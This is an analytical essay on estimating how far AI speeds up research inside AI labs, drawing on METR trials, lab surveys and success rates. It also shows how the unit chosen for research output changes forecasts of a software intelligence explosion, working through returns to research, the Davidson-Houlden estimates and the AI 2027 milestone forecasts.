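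OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would, in theory, give up to have the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, so agents make each person 1.7 times as valuable, which is within METR's range. But extra people partly duplicate each other's work. With a parallel labor exponent of 0.6, having 1.7 times as many people is equivalent to making everyone only 1.4 times as fast.

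### Does eight times the code mean twice the output?

In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's individual researchers. The simplest version of the argument uses one formula:

output multiple = (code multiple)^β

β here is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, not the difficulty exponent. Kwa sets it to a half, which gives √8, or 2.8.

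If coding is half the work, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding can at most double the pace. Kwa gets a higher figure because researchers can change how they work. For example, someone might test twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking for a week about which one to test. The eightfold increase in code rules out a fixed mix of tasks, because if every project needed the same proportions of code and other work, researchers could at most double both. So either the extra code replaces some of the other work, or much of it is waste.

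Kwa shows that the answer hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well code can replace other work.

| σ | Speed-up in coding that explains 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Output multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up in coding is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel when the code multiple is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be 8.

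The answer is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The formula gives exactly 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and 1.7 if they spent a quarter.

The formula also treats every new line as equal to an old one. When Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the output multiple falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code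 when the code multiple began rising from 2.5 in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds a twofold gain plausible but doesn't think this argument establishes it. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the useful increase is less than threefold, and Kwa's simple formula gives about 1.6. These numbers are guesses, but they aren't extreme.

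Rush's objection seems strong because it challenges the assumption that links code to value. Kwa infers that the extra code is worth writing because researchers choose to spend time on it. That inference holds if they divide their time to get the most research done, but they might also write more code because it has become fun or feels more productive than it is. Kwa accepts that all of this is possible and still thinks the true figure is probably above 2, with 2.5 as his central estimate. One reason is that the calculation assumes AI helps only with coding. If AI also makes the other work 1.3 times as fast, the result rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

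With Greenblatt's exponent, if individuals produce 2.8 times as much as before, the whole company progresses 1.8 times as fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a similar result by a different method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

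Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of two. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version of the company's report was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

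### Checking self-reports with a clock

In early 2025, METR tested developers' impressions of AI's effect on their speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Forecasts beforehand ranged from 24% to 40% faster with AI, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

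So the tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers thought (119 / 80). The same proportional error would reduce the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll to about 2.7-fold. But the tools were much weaker then and the developers had less experience with them, so there is no good reason to expect the same error now.

A second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, began in August 2025 to find out how much had changed. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result clearly differs from zero.

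METR believes the real speed-up was larger, because many of the people and tasks that AI helps most never entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

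Withholding a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, so the work goes 1.9 times as fast. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no speed-up. But the developer might never have attempted a 20-hour task without AI, in which case counting 18 hours saved would overstate the value gained, as it does in a survey.

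Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made the hours spent on each task hard to record. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It has also tried a cheaper method, which uses an AI model to estimate how long 5,305 recorded coding sessions by seven of its own staff would have taken without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This range covers only tasks that people gave to AI, so METR treats it as an upper bound on the productivity gain.

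### What OpenAI's success rates mean

In its November report, OpenAI estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in, rather than asking people how productive they feel. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates are closer to research output than tokens are, but they don't scale linearly with the time saved. Suppose researchers hand over 100 three-hour tasks, spend half an hour on each to explain it and check the result, and do every failed task themselves. At a 23% success rate, they save 69 hours of work but spend 50, for a net saving of 19 hours. Doubling the success rate to 46% raises the net saving to 88 hours, more than four times as much.

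The rise may also come partly from what researchers choose to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of tasks that involve writing code for running models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks went from a fifth of the total to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the gain. Using a fixed set of tasks would solve this problem, but the set would gradually stop resembling the company's work.

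OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### Measures of automation and measures of progress

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, alongside human oversight and the use of compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built its index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from internal records and having Claude rate how far AI had automated them, from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

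The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it counts a task only once the task crosses the line between collaboration and leadership. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The index also doesn't measure whether the research got better or faster.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) distinguishes the extent of automation from its effects and proposes a set of measures, some of which track both.

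| Measure | Extent of automation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Early indicator | Yes |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | Early indicator | Yes |
| Staff surveys | Yes | Yes |
| Number of researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' use of time | Yes | No |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Yes | No |
| Distribution of compute | Yes | No |
| Capital share of research spending | Yes | No |
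| What AI systems have permission to do | Yes | No |

Progress here includes the progress of safety research relative to capabilities research. The number of researchers is an input, so it is weak evidence of progress without a measure of results.

Records of how researchers spend their time would help show which row of Kwa's table is closest. If coding now takes a sixth of their time, the first row is about right and AI has made coding more than 20 times as fast. If it takes five sixths, the last row is closer and the speed-up is about fivefold. The records would also show how much time researchers spend checking AI's work.

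The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things like compute rather than people. It rises as companies replace labor with AI, but it can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as higher chip prices. A bigger increase also doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on wages and $100 million on compute, and agents costing another $10 million become able to do half of the researchers' work. If the laboratory dismisses half of its staff, the capital share rises from 50% to 69%, but research goes no faster. If it keeps everyone and gives them new research to do, the share rises only to 52%, and research speeds up. The number of researchers would distinguish the two cases, and Chan and colleagues recommend using their measures in combination for this kind of reason.

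## How the choice of unit changes forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Code volumes and success rates describe how much AI helps researchers today. A forecast of an intelligence explosion also depends on whether that help compounds, so that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Forecasters usually decide this by estimating r, the returns to research, and checking whether it is above 1. But both the estimate and the threshold depend on the unit of output, so a forecaster who changes the unit and still compares r with 1 can reach the wrong conclusion.

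### When progress feeds on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

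Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, or three months of work for two researchers. The third takes 18 papers, or 4.5 months for four researchers, and progress keeps slowing. If every doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the time per doubling shrinks from 2 months to 1.5 and then 1.1, and any number of doublings fits inside eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, where the work grows as fast as the workforce.

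The law of motion for research gives the general condition. Let A be the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Research input then grows in proportion to A, so A can take the place of R. Leaving out constants:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling of A then takes less time than the one before, because its length is multiplied by 2^(β − λ), which is below 1. Since r is λ/β, this happens exactly when r is above 1. In the toy model, where λ is 1, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

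When r is above 1 in the equation, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Real software has limits, so Davidson and Houlden let r fall to zero as software approaches those limits. Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### The same history in another unit

Suppose people record progress as B instead of A, where B = A^k. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers the chips can run and B the efficiency of training. If k is 1.5, B rises 2.8-fold whenever A doubles.

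The growth rate of B is k times the growth rate of A, so the same research appears to bring k times as many doublings. The estimate of r therefore becomes k × r. But the number of AI researchers hasn't changed. Research input still grows in proportion to A, which is B^(1/k), so closing the loop gives:

growth rate of B = k × B^((λ − β)/k)

This still rises only if λ is larger than β, but the threshold for the new estimate is k instead of 1.

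If r is 0.8 and k is 1.5, the estimate in the new unit is 1.2. This is above the old threshold of 1, which suggests an explosion, but the threshold in the new unit is 1.5, so progress fizzles out. The table shows how large the forecasting error can be, assuming that λ is 1 and that the number of AI researchers first doubles after 12 months. The last column shows the forecast of someone who correctly estimates 1.2 from data on B but then assumes that research input will grow in proportion to B.

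| AI researchers (A) | Training efficiency (B) | Month it happens | Month in the mistaken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 26 | 19 |
| 8 | 23 | 43 | 26 |
| 16 | 64 | 63 | 32 |
| No limit | No limit | Never | 63 |

In month 63, when the mistaken forecast has software improving without limit, the chips can actually run 16 researchers.

The order of the rows and the dates in the third column are the same in any unit. If a milestone is a particular event, such as the first AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, changing the unit can't change its date. The value of r, the growth rates and the curvature of the chart all depend on the unit.

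Raising A to a power preserves whether its growth rate is rising or falling, but other relabelings, such as taking its logarithm, don't. Suppose A has gone through 10 doublings by the end of one year, 20 by the end of the next and 31 by the end of the third. It grew 1,024-fold in the second year and 2,048-fold in the third, so its growth rate rose. Over the same two years, the logarithm of A grew by 100% and then by 55%, so its growth rate fell. Anyone who says that AI progress is "superexponential" therefore needs to say which quantity they mean.

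### What the estimates of r measure

The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Elo ratings have no true zero, so a percentage growth rate in Elo would be meaningless, and Epoch instead converts the points into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. Epoch measures research effort by the number of tests that developers run on proposed changes. The estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible.

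For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It compared this with growth in the number of authors publishing in the field.

| Software | What has to fall for output to rise | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Computing time to solve a problem | 1.1 |
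| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | Computing time to solve a problem | 3.5 |

The threshold of 1 applies to measures of how efficiently software runs, because the compute each AI researcher needs determines how many can run on the available chips. Epoch AI warns that the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning don't match the model exactly, since they describe training. Davidson and Houlden base their forecast on the computer vision estimate, which they consider the best available, so they have to convert it to a measure of running efficiency.

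Converting between running efficiency and training efficiency is a change of unit that depends on an uncertain exponent, k. If researchers get the same performance from a model half the size, it costs half as much to run. It also needs about half as much training data, so it costs only about a quarter as much to train. Training efficiency is then the square of running efficiency, so k is 2 and an estimate of 1.4 falls well short of the threshold. Other improvements cut both costs equally, so k is 1 and the same estimate is above the threshold.

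A laboratory can use more efficient training to make a smarter model instead of a cheaper one. Davidson and Houlden therefore measure software in equivalent parallel copies. They count software as having doubled when a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies of the old model would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2.

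| What doubling training efficiency is worth, in doublings of copies | r measured in copies | Threshold for the original estimate of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cheaper running only, low) | 0.7 | 2 |
| 1 (cheaper running only, high) | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1.7 (smarter models, machine-learning experiments) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 (the value they use) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 (smarter models, human productivity) | 3.5 | 0.4 |

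Every row uses the same evidence about computer vision. Whether that evidence points to an explosion depends on how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one smarter researcher, which nobody has measured well.

Davidson and Houlden then adjust the 2.8 four more times:

1. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise it to 4.
2. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't keep running more experiments, which lowers it to 3.
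3. They also can't pick the easy improvements that appear whenever hardware reaches a new scale. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch's 9, so r falls to 1.7.
4. By the time AI can do all the research, software will be closer to its limits, which brings r down to 1.2.

The final estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each later step in the calculation changes r roughly in proportion, so counting a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of copies instead of two would halve the final estimate to 0.6, moving it from above the threshold to below it.

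They check the result by ignoring improvements in how smart models are, and get an r of about 1 to 2, which they call broadly consistent with 1.2. But the check leaves out the three downward adjustments, which would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6 if they apply equally to running efficiency. The case for an explosion in this model therefore depends heavily on AI getting smarter, not just running more efficiently. It is reasonable to expect AI to get smarter, but this part of the calculation has the least evidence.

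Forethought makes similar adjustments less formally. Its best guess for r is 1 to 4 while hardware keeps growing and 0.5 to 2 when hardware is fixed.

#### From r to years of progress

The choice of unit affects both r and the apparent pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency has been doubling every six months, but software measured in copies has been doubling every three months. They assume that fully automated research would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling of copies would take about 11 days.

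After that, acceleration is gradual. With their central values for r and for diminishing returns to parallel labor, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. With an r of 0.6, each would take about 15% longer than the last. How much happens in the first year therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and of at least ten years at about 20%. Years of past progress are a sensible unit because rescaling a capability measure doesn't change the date when AI reached each level. But capabilities beyond today's best models have no dates yet, so "three years of progress" has to mean something like a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities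 as much as it has recently. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Thin data and fixed compute

An estimate of r divides growth in output by growth in research input, and the input figures are weak too. Counting authors in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design that came from computer vision. But including every computer vision researcher would overstate the input, because most of them work on things that don't help language models. A single average growth rate for a field is also not enough to test whether the equation fits.

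*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects figures that allow a different calculation, based on what AI companies spend. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and has a weight of one third, with two thirds for compute, total research input triples every year. Algorithmic efficiency also roughly triples every year, so r is about 1.

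This r applies when people and compute grow together. In a software explosion, AI multiplies the labor while the chips stay fixed. With the same weights, doubling labor alone raises research input by only 26%, so the value to compare with the threshold is a third of r. The same correction would reduce the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5.

Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for fixed compute. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest models, and that laboratories haven't been able to run more of them over time because the models have grown too. If so, extra compute contributed less to past progress than its cost suggests. Whitfill and Wu found that the importance of compute depends on whether the important experiments are that large, but could not settle the question. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software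 intelligence explosion?* finds that, even with a bottleneck, unlimited AI labor would make software progress about 30 times as fast if labor and compute were only mildly complementary.

Fixed training compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of training compute. If training compute stays at 100, better algorithms can raise capability to 10,000 but no further. Gundlach's finding that the largest algorithmic gains appear at large scale suggests a similar dependence on compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the current scale.

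Data could also account for some of the progress that economists attribute to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Better text filtering gives laboratories a gain that they can't repeat indefinitely. But AI might learn to build its own training exercises, which would keep the feedback loop going.

Experiments could answer several of these questions better than more historical statistics. Training old methods on new data, and new methods on old data, would separate progress due to methods from progress due to data. A laboratory could measure how strongly compute limits research by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and compute. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labor. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress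 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, an experiment at the scale of one laboratory would not show what happens when research labor grows a thousandfold.

### Forecasts built on milestones

The date of a milestone doesn't depend on the unit used to measure progress, so a forecaster can try to predict the time between milestones without using an index of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. They start from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assume that training compute stops growing.

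For each milestone, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI's help. They also estimate a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of software progress without AI that equal one week of progress with it.

| Milestone | Unaided time to the next milestone (median) | Progress multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | 5 | March 2027 |
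| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

A simulation raises the multiplier gradually between milestones. Halfway between 5 and 25 on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier is about 11, and four years of unaided work take a little over four months. The multipliers come partly from surveys of researchers and partly from reasoning about bottlenecks. The superhuman coder, for instance, speeds up coding about 100-fold but research only fivefold, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

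The method doesn't need r for its first step, but it does need a unit for the later milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. They measure these gaps on a logarithmic scale of the value of labor, so if the best researcher is worth 10 median researchers, the superintelligent one is worth 1,000. On a linear scale, the gap between the best and the median is 9, and adding twice that to 10 would make the superintelligent researcher worth only 28. AI researchers at these two levels would take very different amounts of time to build.

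The estimates are also highly uncertain. The 80% interval for the last unaided gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this forecast. It estimates when AI could take over all of a company's coding by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a guess at the horizon this would require. In the model, faster coding then speeds up research, but limited compute for experiments constrains the speedup. The model separately tracks "research taste", or how much AI gets out of each experiment by choosing and interpreting it well.

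Taste replaces the number of copies in the explosion condition. As software improves, further improvements get harder to find, but AI with better taste learns more from the same experiments. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, progress can accelerate without more compute or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. Using taste accounts for smarter AI more directly than converting it into copies does, but it requires a scale for taste.

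The new model moved the group's median date for full coding automation three to five years later. The group attributed more of that change to better modeling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence about AI. Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year, which he raised to 30% after considering factors the model left out.

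Using time horizon as the unit has a large effect on forecast dates. The AI Futures Model lets each doubling of the horizon become easier or harder than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this setting alone can move the forecast date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The milestone doesn't depend on the unit, but its forecast date comes from extending a curve whose shape does.

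Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, removed time horizons and cut the parameters from 33 to 8. In his model, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the tasks makes each researcher 100 times as productive.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and he concludes that any reasonable model should predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The model is much easier to check, but it still has to convert effective compute into the share of tasks automated. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, reaching 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much as reaching 50%. He suggests measuring the conversion by counting the tasks AI automates each year,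 or by giving older models the tasks people use newer ones for.

### What one capability point adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues combine the whole loop in one condition, which makes the role of units easier to see. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

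- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- Research effort combines people, AI researchers and compute for experiments.
- Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute.

They take the return to research to be 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last link, they use Epoch's data on models' ECI scores and training compute, in which each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. If capability is measured as e^ECI, its response to efficiency is 6.5, and the condition holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

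Each number depends on the unit of capability, but their product doesn't. If capability were e^(ECI/10) instead, the last link would fall to 0.65 and the middle link would rise tenfold. These changes would cancel because capability appears once as a result and once as a cause. The condition can therefore be stated without ECI. With a return to research of 1, every doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to double research effort.

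#### Are current models past the threshold?

The middle link is the hardest to measure, because studies of productivity rarely report how much more capable the AI was. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it using Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported was real and happened over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

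They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. Whether it is strong enough yet depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Their paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the table shows what each would imply if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

| Kind of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
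|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Main training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Main training, the value in the calculation | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All methods, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the rough figure of 9% is above the threshold, so the conclusion reverses. The last two rows include improvements that the others leave out, so the unit isn't the only thing that changes. A careful calculation would also use the same definition of algorithmic efficiency when estimating how capability responds to it. Even so, the conclusion depends on what people count as research output.

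Other considerations lower the 9% figure. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and research effort also includes compute for experiments, which doesn't become more productive just because engineers do. If labor has half the weight, a fourfold gain in labor only doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point.

An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests agents have become more valuable, but it also means research effort may now be growing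 much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the measured return to research.

#### Narrow progress and temporary spurts

A feedback loop in AI research can accelerate without improving everything people care about. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. An index made mostly of mathematics and programming tests could therefore rise faster and faster while the economy hardly responds. But narrow progress might also improve broad capabilities, for example if AI that optimizes algorithms discovers a way for models to keep learning on the job.

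Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. By Amdahl's law, making that stage 10 times as efficient makes the whole run only 1.8 times as efficient, and another tenfold gain brings the total to just under the limit of 2. The two improvements look equal when only the second stage is measured, but the first improvement reduces the total cost of training much more.

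The loop can also run through the wider economy. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next model more capable. At 9% per ECI point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so economic feedback would have to supply another 0.4 to reach the threshold. Economic feedback takes longer than software improvements, but it relieves the shortage of compute that might otherwise stop the research loop. Local opposition to data centers, limits on electricity and a lack of investment could weaken this feedback.

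In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the numbers very loose and said the most uncertain relationship was how more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, so they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The companies hold the data that would help most: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

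## Measuring progress in human time, money and value

Relabeling a capability scale doesn't change when a model reaches each level, so time is an attractive unit for measuring research output. The progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used in their forecast for AI 2027, is the time a stretch of progress would have taken without AI's help divided by the time it actually took.

The unit used to measure progress does not affect the multiplier. Suppose progress from level a to level b takes time T with AI and time U without it, so the multiplier is U/T. Now replace every level x with f(x), where f is any function that keeps the levels in the same order. A technology reaches f(b) at the same moment it reaches b, so T, U and their ratio stay the same.

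A ratio of speeds is less robust. The speed of progress in the new unit is the old speed multiplied by f′(x), the slope of f at the current level. This factor cancels in a ratio of two speeds at the same level, but not at different levels. The 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index scores compares speeds at different levels, so it holds only if an index point represents as much progress for recent models as for earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include that uncertainty.

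### The path without AI

Calculating the multiplier requires comparing progress with AI to an estimate of what progress would have been without it. Suppose a model's error rate fell from 20% to 10% in the last year before AI began to help with research, and from 10% to 2.5% in the following year. To estimate how long the second improvement would have taken without AI, we have to extend the earlier trend, most simply as a straight line.

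| Unit of the straight line | Year without AI's help | Year with AI's help | Estimated time without AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 90% | 90% to 97.5% | 9 months | 0.75 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| Tasks per error | 5 to 10 | 10 to 40 | 6 years | 6 |

Depending on the unit we use to measure progress, we might estimate that AI slowed research by a quarter, doubled its pace or made it six times as fast. The multiplier would be the same in any unit if we knew how research progressed both with and without AI, but we have to estimate one of those histories, and that estimate depends on the unit.

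The baseline is also uncertain in METR's work on Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Either the earlier figures understated Anthropic's models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. More disclosure might not settle such questions, because METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

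Kokotajlo and Lifland define the path without AI with several rules. Researchers on that path may experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, but may not use them to choose experiments or write code. Training compute can barely grow. The number of researchers and the compute for experiments follow the past trends of a fictional leading company, regardless of which real company is being assessed. Without this last rule, a company could raise its multiplier by laying off staff whom AI had made obsolete, because the remaining staff would progress more slowly without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the rules inelegant and invite better ones.

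The rules also make the multiplier hard to compare with other figures. Mowshowitz considers METR's doubling to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, but that doubling includes the effect of growing training compute, which Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier excludes.

Even a perfectly measured multiplier is linear in effort, not impact. A company with a multiplier of 2 gets through two years of unaided work in one year. Those two years count equally even if the first would have halved the cost of training and the second would have cut it by only 5%. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave diminishing returns out of the multiplier, partly because the obvious corrections depend heavily on choices like whether to take the logarithm of the output measure.

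Years of unaided work add up and don't saturate. But AI may eventually make discoveries that people could never have made alone, and the multiplier for such a discovery is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland aren't sure how to handle this, but they suggest reading a multiplier of a million as a loose summary of a world in which AI is 1,000 times as fast in some fields and infinitely fast in others.

An experiment can replace the imagined history with a comparison group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. The program further trained an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8.

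This is a time ratio for the same result, so it would be much the same whether METR measured the program's speed in seconds or logarithms. The choice can still affect a group's average, though not its median. Comparing two models also avoids the need to recruit people willing to work without AI, a requirement that spoiled METR's second trial with software developers. But the result doesn't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. It also includes only human hours, so a model that used ten times as much compute to save the same time would look equally good.

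### Three times as fast, in effective compute

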